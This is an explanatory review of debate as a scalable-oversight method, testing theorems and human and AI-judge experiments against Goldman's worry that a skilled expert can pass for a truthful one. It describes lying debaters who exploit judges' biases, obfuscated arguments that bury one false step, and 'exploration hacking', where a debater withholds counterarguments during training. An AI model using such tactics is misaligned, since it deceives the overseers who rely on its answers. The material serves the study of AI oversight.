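| Track records | Favours the expert who has been right more often | Drops it within a debate, though designers can test the system on known answers |

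## Do the theorems show that skill cannot pass for truth?

In the debate about the primes up to 16, Alice gains nothing by sounding sure of herself, because the judge only adds up her counts and tests one number. This is the best reason to think that the theorems answer Goldman, who feared that a skilled debater could look like the better expert. If the judge has the right rule and both sides play as well as possible, the debater with the true answer always has a winning reply, so eloquence can't help the other side.

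The result is stronger than this summary suggests, because the debater with the true answer can force a win against any opponent, not only against one who also plays perfectly. If Alice gives the true total and the correct count at every split, Bob loses however skilled he is.

But Goldman was worried about experts of unequal skill, such as an ordinary toxicologist who is right about PCBs and a brilliant one who is wrong. The ordinary one will make mistakes, and nobody designed the juror to judge this question. Whether the theorem helps this juror depends on how much of it still holds without those two premises.

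### When the truthful side makes mistakes

A beginner with a forced win in chess will often lose to a grandmaster. The same can happen to Bob. Suppose Alice lies about the total and Bob knows it. At each split, he has to challenge the half she miscounted. If he challenges the other half by mistake, everything she says from then on can be true, and he can't go back.

Suppose Bob picks the wrong half 5% of the time. With 16 numbers there are four splits, and he gets them all right with probability 0.95⁴, or 81%, so Alice's lie survives in about 19% of games. With about a million numbers there are 20 splits, and her lie survives in about 64%.

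| Numbers in the range | Splits | Alice's lie survives | Judge's confidence in Alice after she wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 19% | 84% |
| 1,024 | 10 | 40% | 71% |
| About a million | 20 | 64% | 61% |
| About a billion | 30 | 79% | 56% |

The last column assumes that the judge initially thought Alice equally likely to be lying or telling the truth, and that Alice always wins when she tells the truth. The reasoning is the same as for the coached experts' figures. Alice's win is evidence for her answer only to the extent that she would have lost with a false one, and with a billion numbers she would usually have won anyway.

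Halving the range keeps the debate short, but every split gives Bob another chance to go wrong. To catch the lie 95% of the time over a million numbers, he can make a mistake at no more than about one split in 390. For the primes up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit is about one in 19,500. Mistakes can also make a truthful Alice lose. If she miscounts a half at 5% of splits, a perfect Bob will beat her in 64% of debates over a million numbers, even though her total was right.

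These figures assume that Bob's mistakes are random, which favors him. If Alice knows what he finds difficult, she can put her lie there. If she can arrange every split so that he goes wrong 20% of the time, her lie will survive about 99% of debates over a million numbers. Irving and colleagues also worry that a much stronger debater could get away with lies. They accept that no practical system will play optimally, but hope that debaters who come close will still try to be honest and merely miss some arguments. They describe this hope as far from a solid argument.

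Repeating the debate helps if Bob's mistakes are independent. Suppose Alice has to win ten debates in a row about the same total. If she is truthful and makes no mistakes, she will always win all ten. If she is lying, she will win all ten only about 1% of the time, even when the total is over a million numbers. But if Bob always gets one kind of number wrong, she can hide the lie there in every debate, and the last nine debates won't make him any more likely to catch it.

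### Equal opponents

Irving and colleagues propose self-play as a remedy for unequal skill, with copies of one model debating each other. This is an advantage over the courtroom, where nobody can make two toxicologists equally good at arguing.

The truthful copy could still lose, because lying may be easier than refuting a lie even when both debaters have the same ability. In a football penalty, the kicker and the goalkeeper may be equally good athletes, but the kicker usually scores because scoring is easier than saving. Irving and colleagues left the central question of whether lying is easier to experiment. The theorem can't settle it because it assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power.

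Self-play also has to produce good debaters, and Irving and colleagues know of no theory showing that it will settle on optimal play. They describe a cycle that might occur instead, in which both copies of the model learn to be honest and to expose lies. Once neither lies, they lose the ability to expose lies. Then one of them starts lying again and wins for a while. Training against a pool of earlier opponents sometimes prevents such cycles, but it isn't guaranteed to.

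### A judge with opinions of their own

Human judges are prone to what psychologists call belief bias, the tendency to rate an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. Irving and colleagues consider what happens if Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes. Bob's refutation may rest on premises that both debaters accept but the judge doesn't. Since a debate follows only one line of argument, Bob may never get to defend them.

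Better debaters would not necessarily improve the verdict. Irving and colleagues expect optimal players to try to change the judge's bias, which helps only if the bias is easier to reduce than to amplify. Perfect debaters will find a judge's weakness, as they did with the judge who believed that 15 is prime.

Judges also have limited patience, and might follow any three consecutive statements of a hundred-statement debate but lose track of the whole. The theorem still holds for a judge who only checks short stretches, but Irving and colleagues suspect that people who judge this way would make more mistakes. They suggest that a debate isn't working if the judge's opinion still swings with every new statement at the end.

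### Misleading a judge with true statements

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a mathematical model of an impatient judge. The world is a long list of features, and the answer to a question depends on some of them. Both debaters know every feature. Each opens with an answer, and then they take turns revealing up to N features each. They cannot lie about a feature, because the judge could check any that the opponent disputed. The judge updates their belief correctly on each feature but ignores that the debaters chose which ones to reveal. Each debater scores better the closer their opening answer is to the judge's final belief.

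If the answer depends on N features or fewer, the debate's result is correct, because either debater can reveal every relevant feature alone. If the answer depends on even one more feature, the result can be as wrong as possible.

Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question that cause trouble. One is like asking whether a bridge is safe when its safety depends on all ten of its bolts being sound. Suppose they all are, but the judge initially gives each bolt a 50% chance of being sound. Alice has five turns and shows the judge five sound bolts. Bob spends his turns describing the paint. The judge now gives the bridge a 1 in 32 chance of being safe, or about 3%. Perfectly skilled debaters would foresee this and both open by saying "3%", although they know that the bridge is safe.

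Another kind is like a lamp that is lit when an odd number of its ten switches are on. The judge may know no more about whether the lamp is lit than at the start until the debaters have revealed all ten switches. A judge who expects switches to be off and keeps hearing about ones that are on will feel sure after every statement and change their mind after the next.

The remaining kind rewards stalling. Bob raises an unlikely problem, such as a steel recall, and Alice has to use her turns to explain that the builders replaced the steel. If each objection takes one turn to raise and three to answer, Alice can answer only one in five turns.

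Kovařík and Carey suggest testing a debate by reversing the order of the speakers. If the judge ends at 30% with one order and 70% with the other, at least one of those results must be wrong by 20 percentage points or more. But a debate can pass this test and still fail badly. In the bridge example, the judge ends at 3% whoever speaks first.

In the bridge example, the result depends heavily on the judge's rule. A shrewder judge would ask why Bob, who knew about every bolt, talked about paint. Under the one-flaw rule, Alice would claim that all ten bolts are sound, and Bob would have to name a bad one or lose. Kovařík and Carey think general claims of this kind are probably critical to the success of debate, but their model leaves them out. They also leave biased judges and unequal debaters to later work, so the model does not cover Goldman's case directly. It does show that a judge who takes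 each true statement at face value can go wrong even when neither debater lies or is more skilled than the other.

Even simple evidence can mislead such a judge if time is short. Suppose ten independent facts each double the odds that Alice is right, and four others each halve them. A judge who heard all fourteen would be 98% confident in her. If each debater has time for only four facts, the judge hears four on each side and stays at 50%.

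Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, look for rules that avoid this. For example, a politician wants to know whether rises in the minimum wage have tended to go with higher or lower productivity. One economist can cite 32 real examples and the other only 8, but the politician has time to check just four from each. Both can supply four, so the number of examples doesn't help the politician decide between them.

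The politician can instead announce a random ranking of every possible set of four examples, and side with whichever economist produces the higher-ranked set. An economist with 32 examples can make 35,960 sets, and one with 8 can make only 70, so the economist with more examples will have the higher-ranked set about 99.8% of the time. Fluency doesn't affect the result, but the rule works only if the side that is right has more checkable examples and both economists can search through their sets to find the best one.

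A judge cannot always find such a rule, though. In Heckett and Conitzer's general model, even deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete.

### Less work for the honest side

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) comes closer to Goldman's case of unequal skill. It describes debates that the honest side can win in polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The earlier result by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, that a judge need read only a few dozen bits, concerns the judge's effort, while this one also limits the honest debater's.

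The simplest version applies cross-examination to Alice's entire argument, which she writes out in steps that a person could check. The judge again checks only the step that Bob disputes. If her conclusion is false, at least one of the steps must be false, however brilliant she is. Bob can find a false step without matching her skill by going through the steps carefully, which takes him about as long as working through the argument himself.

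For the primes up to a million, Alice would list the result of testing each number, and Bob would repeat the tests until one of his results differed from hers. He would no longer have to guess which half of the range was wrong. Nobody could write such a list for the numbers up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so this method can't settle the question for that range.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for people who disagree. In their example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps students learn, and leaves out one study because of a flaw. She has to predict what share of human raters would agree that the study has this flaw, say three quarters. If Bob disputes her prediction, the judge asks some raters, and Alice loses if the share who agree is too far from what she predicted.

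The number of human ratings needed does not grow with the length of the review, provided that slight changes in the raters' opinions could change the final answer only slightly, but it can still be very large. If the probability of the final answer never shifts by more than the raters' probabilities do, the constants in the published protocol require about 20 million ratings of the disputed step. Better proofs could probably reduce this number.

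The honest side's advantage also depends on two demanding conditions. Someone must be able to write the whole argument in steps that people can check, and the debaters must be able to predict human judgements accurately. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what happens if people are wrong about some of the steps.

### Right, but unable to show it

When an argument is too long to write out, an honest debater can know that it is wrong without being able to say where. *Debate update* gives a recipe for such obfuscated arguments. To defend a false claim F, Alice picks another statement, A, that is as likely to be true as false. She then claims both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but Bob can't tell which unless he knows whether A is true. She defends each of them in the same way, and after ten rounds she has made 1,024 claims, of which one is false. Bob has a 50% chance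 of picking the half with the flaw at each split, so he finds it in one debate out of 1,024. He can tell the judge that there is a mistake somewhere, but a liar could say the same about a long honest argument. The researchers found that they could apparently build such arguments for every physics question they were studying. Alice doesn't need to be any cleverer than Bob, so self-play between equals doesn't prevent the problem.

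In prover–estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues introduced in 2025, Alice breaks her claim into smaller ones and Bob estimates how likely each is to be true, so he no longer has to find the flaw. Alice then picks an estimate and says whether it is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that claim until a person judges the last one. If one of ten claims is false and neither debater knows which, Bob can put each at 90% and still say that the conclusion is false. Alice can't gain by challenging an estimate, because she doesn't know which claim is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has one that requires comparable computing power and keeps her average gain from false answers small. They also prove that an honest Alice can win if she knows whether her smaller claims are true and has a stable argument, meaning one whose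 conclusion does not depend on small changes in the probabilities of its parts.

An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each part has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of being wrong. A claim about what most studies show has a ρ of about 4 if two thirds of the studies support it. A proof with 100 steps, all of them necessary, has a ρ of 100. Alice may lose if she is honest but has only a fragile argument, even a correct one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because it makes the game less useful without letting false answers win. The current version of their paper also corrects an error in an earlier version's main theorem, caused by how they had defined stability.

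*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* covers the same kind of question, but Bob has to do even less. Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 papers support her claim, and that a majority would settle it. If the claim is false, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he will catch her about a quarter of the time, without having read any of the papers. If the argument has three levels like this, he will catch her in at least one debate in 64, so 190 debates give him a 95% chance of catching her at least once, whereas checking everything would take nearly a million judgements.

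If Alice instead says that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support her, one mistake could overturn her claim. Bob can then object that the argument is too sensitive, and she loses. These rules guarantee that honesty is the best strategy on every question, whatever the opponent does, while prover–estimator debate guarantees it only on average. The paper also proves that no other rules can do substantially better if they can use human judgement only by asking for it. A mediocre Bob can therefore compete with a brilliant Alice, but only if robust arguments are enough to settle the question and the person who judges the last claim gets it right.

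### What a safety case would still need

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, or UK AISI, sketched one for a system that does AI research inside an isolated data centre and has learned to answer honestly through debate. The developer would have to show that training had brought the debaters close to optimal play, that such debaters rarely give wrong answers, that their error rate stays low in use, and that the remaining errors are too few to cause a disaster.

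UK AISI says the developer would still need debate rules that defeat obfuscated arguments, arguments stable enough for those rules to work, and human judgements that are good enough. Random errors in those judgements should average out over training, but errors that many people share won't, and UK AISI expects this to be one of the hardest parts.

The list also includes a problem that could arise even if both debaters were skilled and evenly matched. A debater might know a good counterargument and not use it, so training never reinforces it. UK AISI calls this exploration hacking and does not yet know how to rule it out. If Bob left a point unanswered, the judge could not tell whether he had no answer or was withholding one. Overall, UK AISI says that its argument isn't that strong with current techniques.

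### What is left of Goldman's worry

The theorems show that a liar cannot win through charm alone if the honest side can find the flaw in the lie and the judge can check it. Goldman's novice lacks this protection, because the novice can see only that each point received some reply.

The original theorem assumes that the honest side can find the flaw. Later work makes this assumption much weaker. Bob need only be diligent if Alice can write out the whole argument, and he need only pick claims at random if the argument is robust. For long and fragile arguments, he still has to be good enough to find the mistake. The designers of an AI system can at least measure how often he succeeds. A juror who listens to two toxicologists has no reason to assume that the one who is right is also good enough to find the other's mistake, because that is what was in doubt.

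The theorems don't rule out a debater who wins by exploiting the judge, because they take the judge's rule as given and define winning by it. If jurors believe confident witnesses, then confidence is a winning move, and better debaters will use it more.

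## Do people pick the right one of two opposed experts?

No theorem can establish which arguments persuade real listeners, so researchers have to observe how listeners decide. Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) reported the closest laboratory version of Goldman's case in *Competition in the Courtroom*.

### An honest expert and a liar

Students answered two-choice problems from the SAT, an American college entrance test, with 60 seconds for each. They earned 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and lost nothing for a blank. Some students worked alone. For the rest, the experimenter picked two people at random before each problem, showed them the correct answer, and had each recommend an answer to the others.

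One of these two experts earned 50 cents for every listener who got the problem right and lost 50 cents for every listener who got it wrong. The other had the opposite deal. The listeners knew that one expert was on their side, but not which. The experimenter read the recommendations aloud, so nobody could judge the experts by their voices, and chose a new pair for each problem, so nobody could build a reputation.

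In some sessions the experts also exchanged reasons. Each had three turns and could write a reason or pick one from a list of correct and incorrect ones, but could not switch answers. The listeners read the transcript before deciding. In other sessions the experts gave no reasons, but the experimenter fined them for lying.

| What listeners had to go on | Less skilled listeners | More skilled listeners | Easy problems | Difficult problems |
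|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (working alone) | 9¢ | 16¢ | 29¢ | 2¢ |
| Bare competing claims | 7¢ | 19¢ | 25¢ | 13¢ |
| Claims with an exchange of reasons | 27¢ | 34¢ | 45¢ | 12¢ |
| Bare claims, $1 fine for lying | 28¢ | 32¢ | 44¢ | 36¢ |
| Bare claims, $15 fine for lying | 35¢ | 36¢ | 53¢ | 40¢ |

The figures are average earnings per problem, estimated with a statistical model, which is why one exceeds the 50-cent maximum. The less skilled listeners were those whose maths scores were below the group's median, though some had still done better than 85% of test-takers nationally. A problem counted as difficult if fewer than half of the students working alone got it right.

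Bare claims did not help the less skilled listeners, as one would expect if two contradictory assertions give a novice equal reason to believe each. Reasons helped them a great deal. At 9 cents a problem, right answers outnumber wrong ones by 18 per 100 problems, and at 27 cents by 54.

On difficult problems, however, listeners who read the reasons earned no more than those who heard bare claims. Bare claims did help a little there, perhaps because the experts sometimes agreed. When both gave the right answer, listeners tended to believe them. Boudreau and McCubbins suggest that the reasons were too hard to follow, or that the experts ended up accusing each other of lying. Reasons seem to have helped by letting listeners spot a bad step, which is direct justification. If listeners could also tell who was right from the way the experts argued, reading the reasons should have raised their earnings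 on difficult problems too.

This counts against indirect justification less than it seems to, because Goldman's inference is meant to detect a difference in expertise, and the two experts in the experiment had none. Both had seen the correct answer, and they differed only in what they stood to gain. Goldman's two toxicologists disagree because at least one of them is mistaken, and a mistaken person may run out of replies sooner than a liar who knows the truth. The experiment is closer to the debate game, in which the two sides know the same things and want opposite verdicts. The listeners also had only a minute to decide and could not ask questions.

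The fines worked differently. An expert could gain at most $11 by lying to the usual 11 listeners, so a $15 fine always made honesty the better choice. The listeners knew this because they had taken a quiz on the payments, so they could trust the experts without following any mathematics. Even with a $1 fine, far less than a successful liar could gain, earnings on difficult problems were three times as high as with reasons. But the experimenter could impose fines only by already knowing the answers, and a court that already knew which toxicologist was wrong would not need a jury to choose between them.

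### A strong study and a weak one

Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, used a dispute much like Bob's. A worker with colon cancer blamed PCBs, and two experts described rat studies that reached opposite conclusions. One study had a control group, realistic doses and peer review, and the other had none of these. The experts had similar credentials and fees, and the researchers varied which side had the better study. They counted a verdict as accurate if it agreed with the better study, regardless of PCBs' actual effects on people.

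The jurors were 192 undergraduates in 32 juries of six, who listened to a recorded trial. All of them heard lawyers question the experts about their credentials, their fees and how often they testified for the same side. Half also heard a lawyer point out the flaws in the weaker study, and these jurors leaned more confidently towards the accurate verdict. Before discussing the case, both groups found the two experts about equally credible. Afterwards, jurors who had heard about the flaws rated the strong expert 5.1 out of 6 and the weak one 3.5. The other jurors rated them 4.8 and 4.4.

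A layperson who would not have thought to ask about a control group can evidently use the point once somebody raises it, as the debate game requires. Questions about fees and credentials, the usual way to discredit an expert, did much less to help people tell the two experts apart.

The juries' verdicts were still poor. Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the accurate verdict. About a fifth reached no agreement within half an hour, so roughly as many must have sided with the weak expert as with the strong one.

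In the recorded discussions, about 80% of jurors' remarks about the experts concerned the research, and 14% concerned things like credentials and pay, which the researchers had made irrelevant. Yet juries that spent more of their time on these irrelevant matters were somewhat more likely to reach the accurate verdict. Jurors who already favoured the better study became more persuasive when they added such remarks, while those who favoured the weaker study became less persuasive. The evidence for this is thin, as there were only 32 juries. If this holds up, irrelevant points can help the right side, but mainly when its supporters also have good points about the research.

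### The debater who won't be pinned down

In the second half of 2019, a team at OpenAI had people play the debate game. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes what went wrong and how they changed the rules. The team chose short, tricky physics questions, such as what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. One debater honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading.

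The first judges were online workers, who rushed. The team then recruited clever, motivated judges, who could question the debaters and spent about an hour on each debate, but the results were still unreliable. The team published no accuracy rate from these trials because it had stopped making statistical comparisons and was looking for rules that would give honesty an obvious advantage.

Dishonest debaters often escaped by ignoring questions, pretending to misunderstand them or calling them too vague to answer. In one debate, the honest side asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly. The dishonest debater asked what that meant and added a new question, to gain time and take control of the conversation. Some dishonest debaters broke the problem down in a misleading way and then made only true statements about the parts. Judges lost track of which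 objections had been answered, and Goldman's novice would have had the same trouble, because an evasive expert still gives a reply.

The team responded by focusing each round on one disputed claim, but this exposed another problem, ambiguity. In their example, a lying debater says there are five primes up to 10, with three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". There are only four: 2, 3, 5 and 7. If "between" includes 5, the second count is right, but the liar has counted 5 twice. If it excludes 5, the two counts can be added, but the second is wrong because 7 is the only prime in that range. The liar can use the first meaning to defend the count and the second to defend the sum. In the physics debates, "the iceberg" sometimes included the air trapped in it and sometimes didn't.

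Their solution was a rule they called cross-examination, which lets a debater question a copy of the opponent from earlier in the debate, before it knew which claim would be attacked. (A different procedure of the same name has one debater point to a faulty step in the judge's calculation.) If the copy says that "between" excludes 5, the honest debater attacks the count, and if it says that "between" includes 5, the honest debater attacks the sum. If several copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. The questioning happens outside the main debate, so it takes little of the judge's time. In theory, the rule raises the limit of the game from PSPACE to NEXP.

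People can't be copied as a program can, so they had to approximate the cross-examination rule. One method was to return to an earlier round whenever a debater seemed to have changed what a phrase meant, settle the meaning, and replay the debate from there. Barnes and colleagues also proposed teams of two, in which one partner would wait outside the room to be questioned later, but they had not tried this. They thought cross-examination helped in practice, but gave only examples as evidence. A court could use part of this idea by having two toxicologists define their terms in writing before either hears the other's objections.

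Cross-examination doesn't help when neither debater can find the flaw in an argument. Barnes ran into this while playing both sides of a question about water squirting from two pipes. The dishonest side used the Bernoulli principle, which relates the pressure of a fluid to its speed, to argue that one jet would go further. Barnes was fairly sure this was wrong, because it would have made a perpetual motion machine possible, but could not say which step was wrong. This was an early case of what the team later called the obfuscated arguments problem.

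### Two reading tests, two results

Later experimenters mostly turned from physics to reading comprehension, because it is easy to give debaters a text and keep it from the judge. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), people who knew a long passage wrote one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Judges who had not read the whole passage did no better with the arguments than without them. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments, and judges again did about as well without arguments as with them.

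A year later, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) reported a benefit from debate, using questions from the same collection. The 19 participants, 12 of them from New York University's debating team, took turns as debaters and judges. The debaters had read a science fiction story, and the judge saw only the passages they chose to quote, which the software marked as genuine. The judge could question the debaters and decide when to stop, but lost a few points for each extra round.

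The researchers compared debate with consultancy, in which one expert argues before the judge and defends the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. A gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the two methods were equally good. When the lone expert defended the wrong answer, judges believed it 40% of the time. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds against 4.0, and revealed only 3.5% of the story.

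Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons why their result differs from the earlier ones. Their debaters had to expect another challenge as long as the judge remained unconvinced, whereas Parrish's never faced more than one rebuttal. Their judges could also ask questions. Finally, their judges had only the arguments, while Parrish's had 90 seconds to skim the passage and may have learned more from that than from the arguments.

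The two teams also made different comparisons. Parrish's team asked whether arguments add anything to a quick look at the evidence, while Michael's asked whether a rival adds anything to a lone expert who may be lying. The answer could be no to one and yes to the other. Michael's comparison is more relevant to Goldman's novice, who can't usefully skim the toxicology. But Michael's judges had quotations that were certain to be genuine, and in that respect their task was easier than a juror's.

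The judges' mistakes bear on Goldman's worry about debating skill. In 46% of the roughly two dozen debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. In 38% the judge overlooked a clear argument, and in 33% the judge stopped too soon, either after one round or straight after changing their mind. The researchers blamed rhetoric and style in only 8%, and other superficial behaviour in 13%. (One debate could have several faults.) Rhetoric and style were therefore a minor problem, but unlike most jurors, these judges were mostly experienced debaters and learned the right answer after every session.

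When the team replaced the human experts with GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. GPT-4 was a poor liar, and judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer alone. Michael and colleagues conclude that more skilful experts make debate more accurate and consultancy less so. If so, skill on both sides does Goldman's novice less harm than skill on one. The evidence is only suggestive, because neither of GPT-4's results differed reliably from the human ones. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a later talk about the experiment, also cautions that the experiment covered a single domain.

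### Judges who start out wrong

Michael's judges had almost no opinion beforehand because they hadn't read the story. Jurors often do have opinions beforehand, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026) tested whether debate can correct such opinions. The researchers chose ten scientific and technical developments that many people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and supersonic passenger aircraft. For each development, they wrote ten pairs of specific statements, one true and one false.

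Each participant first gave an opinion on a general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, and then chose between two specific statements. Some participants then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each defending one statement in three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. Other participants questioned a single copy, which defended the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. The researchers analysed 507 human judgments, including some from people who discussed the debate in groups.

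| Format and general belief at the start | People | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, correct belief | 47 | 62% | 70% |
| Debate, mistaken belief | 45 | 20% | 44% |
| Consultancy, correct belief | 48 | 60% | 58% |
| Consultancy, mistaken belief | 32 | 38% | 34% |

Overall, debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. It had also helped human judges in earlier experiments by Akbir Khan and colleagues. Consultancy left accuracy about the same (51.3% before, 48.8% after) but raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100.

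The debates seem to have helped people find the right statement, although their final accuracy of 57.6% was not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Of the 54 people who began with the wrong statement, 19 switched to the right one, while only 4 of the 38 who began with the right statement gave it up. Because most people started out wrong, confusion alone could have raised accuracy toward 50%, but people who had started guessing would have abandoned right answers about as readily as wrong ones.

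Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. The debate group began ten points behind the consultancy group and ended nine points ahead, but with samples this small, the final gap could easily be due to chance. Most of the people with mistaken general beliefs also chose the false statement after the debate, even though they had just read a capable defence of the true one.

These judges had no certified quotations and were not allowed to look anything up, so they were closer to Goldman's novice than Michael's judges were. Some arguments may have worked by reminding them of something they half knew. For example, in a debate about American policy in the 1970s, one side pointed out that Concorde had carried passengers, while the other insisted that nobody can ban what doesn't exist. A reader who remembers Concorde can settle that point without expertise.

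Combining judges' answers improved accuracy further. When the researchers grouped the answers of people who had read the same debate into threes and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43% before the debate to 63% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65%. Live discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy further. Confidence also somewhat predicted accuracy. Among people who had read a debate, those at least 75% confident were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for everyone.

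The researchers gave the same debates to AI models chosen to be weaker than the debaters, and the results varied widely. With no instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% right to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also told models to hold a correct or a mistaken general belief. When told to hold a mistaken one, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 4% to 20%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 13% to 8%, and GPT-5.2 from 17% to 6%.

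Part of this contrast with people comes from the test itself. Models that already knew most of the answers had little room to improve. Those with an assigned belief were told to answer from that perspective but to revise it if the debate gave them strong enough reasons, so some may have kept the belief to follow the instruction rather than because the argument failed to persuade them. Neither explanation covers Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, which fell from 72% to 48% with no assigned belief. Designers who want a model to judge most of the debates would therefore have to test that model, since a debate that corrects people may mislead it.

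## Do AI debaters win by being right or by exploiting the judge?

Stronger debaters may lead a judge to the truth more often, or they may just get better at exploiting the judge's weaknesses. Researchers have mostly used AI judges to test which happens, because people can't judge debates fast enough to train a model.

### More persuasive debaters

Khan and colleagues (2024) tested AI debaters on the kind of reading task that Michael and colleagues had used, in which the judge can't read the story. To make a debater more persuasive, the researchers had it write several arguments and kept the one a judge model rated highest. After a debate, AI judges were right 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help, and human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60%. Judges were right more often when both debaters were more persuasive.

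In this test, greater debating skill favored the right answer because it helped the honest side more. Both debaters got better at finding and presenting evidence, but a story usually contains better evidence for the right answer than for a wrong one. This helps a novice less when one expert is skilled and the other is clumsy.

Choosing the best of several arguments optimizes a debater less strongly than training does. An early attempt to train debaters did not significantly improve the judge's accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success, again with stories that the judge could not read.

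When the story is hidden from the judge, debaters can help just by telling the judge what is in it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* notes that debate has less of an advantage when the judge can read the passage too, which suggests that some of the benefit comes from giving the judge evidence rather than from helping the judge check it. Kenton and colleagues (2024) gave weaker AI judges questions in mathematics, coding and logic, and let them see everything the debaters saw. Debate then had a smaller advantage over consultancy. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that in some cases judges did better by answering the question themselves.

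Khan's result suggests that skilled debaters help a judge who lacks the relevant text but could answer the question after reading it. Kenton's weaker results leave it unclear how much such debaters help a judge who has the text but can't understand it, like a juror with the PCB studies.

### Objections the judge can check

In *When does debate help a weak judge?* and the longer *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied judges who can see everything. One copy of a strong model proposes an answer to a programming problem or a logic puzzle. Another copy, the critic, says whether it agrees and why, and both can then make further speeches. A weaker model decides whether the answer is right. They compared debate with a version of consultancy in which the proposer defends its own answer alone and never has to defend an answer it thinks is wrong.

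They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on right answers and its performance on wrong ones. If 60.8% of the answers were right, a judge who approved all of them would be 60.8% accurate but have a macro-F1 of only 38%.

| Debaters and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy | Judge did its own checking, consultancy | Judge did its own checking, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
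| Claude Opus 4.6, judged by Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, judged by Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, judged by gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, judged by Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

The last two gains could easily be due to chance, unlike the first three. But the first three are smaller when measured by plain accuracy (10.9, 10.8 and 7.6 points), and a simpler instruction to the judge cut the Qwen gain from 14.0 points to 7.3.

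Elasky and colleagues think debate helped when two conditions held. The critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objection instead of summarising it as testimony. Neither condition held in either of the two unsuccessful pairings, so the five pairings can't show how much each condition matters on its own.

One of the programming problems shows what checking an objection involves. It gives two numbers, n and s, and asks for a tree with n points whose subtree sizes add up to s. A point's subtree is the point plus everything that hangs below it. Three points can form only two shapes. If two points hang from the top one, the sizes are 3, 1 and 1, which add up to 5. If the points form a chain, the sizes are 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 6. The proposer's program ruled out totals smaller than n, so it would try to build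 a three-point tree with the impossible total of 3.

Without a critic, the judge worked through the examples in the problem and an easy case with two points, found nothing wrong, and approved the program. When there was a critic, it pointed out that the smallest total is 2n − 1, because the top point counts n and each of the others counts at least 1. The judge worked this out for itself, tried n = s = 3, and rejected the program.

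That is direct argumentative justification, because the judge had checked the failed case for itself, and one failed case is enough to show that a program is wrong.

Approving a program, by contrast, means trusting that the critic would have found any fault. This may be why debate mainly helped judges reject wrong answers. With Gemini, the share of verdicts that approved a wrong answer fell from 18.3% under consultancy to 8.3% under debate. It fell from 27.7% to 18.5% with Opus and from 16.0% to 8.7% with the larger Qwen models. The judges did not reject more right answers under debate.

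### An objection that the judge ignored

In another debate, the smaller gpt-oss model judged a program only a few lines long. The program sets m to 1, doubles m while it is smaller than n, and then prints 4 × m. When n is 0, it never doubles m, so it prints 4, but the correct answer is 1. In its last speech, the critic said that the program fails when n is 0, but wrongly claimed that it would print 0.

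The objection was exoteric, because anyone who can follow those few lines can see that the program fails. The judge drew up a table of checks, but in the row for 0 it wrote that the program had a special rule for this case and printed 1. The program has no such rule. The judge approved the program and said it was 99% confident.

The judge appeared to have direct justification, but it had made up one of the premises. Counting unanswered points would not have helped much either. The two sides gave their speeches simultaneously in each round, so the proposer could not answer an objection raised in the last round, and its silence was not evidence against it.

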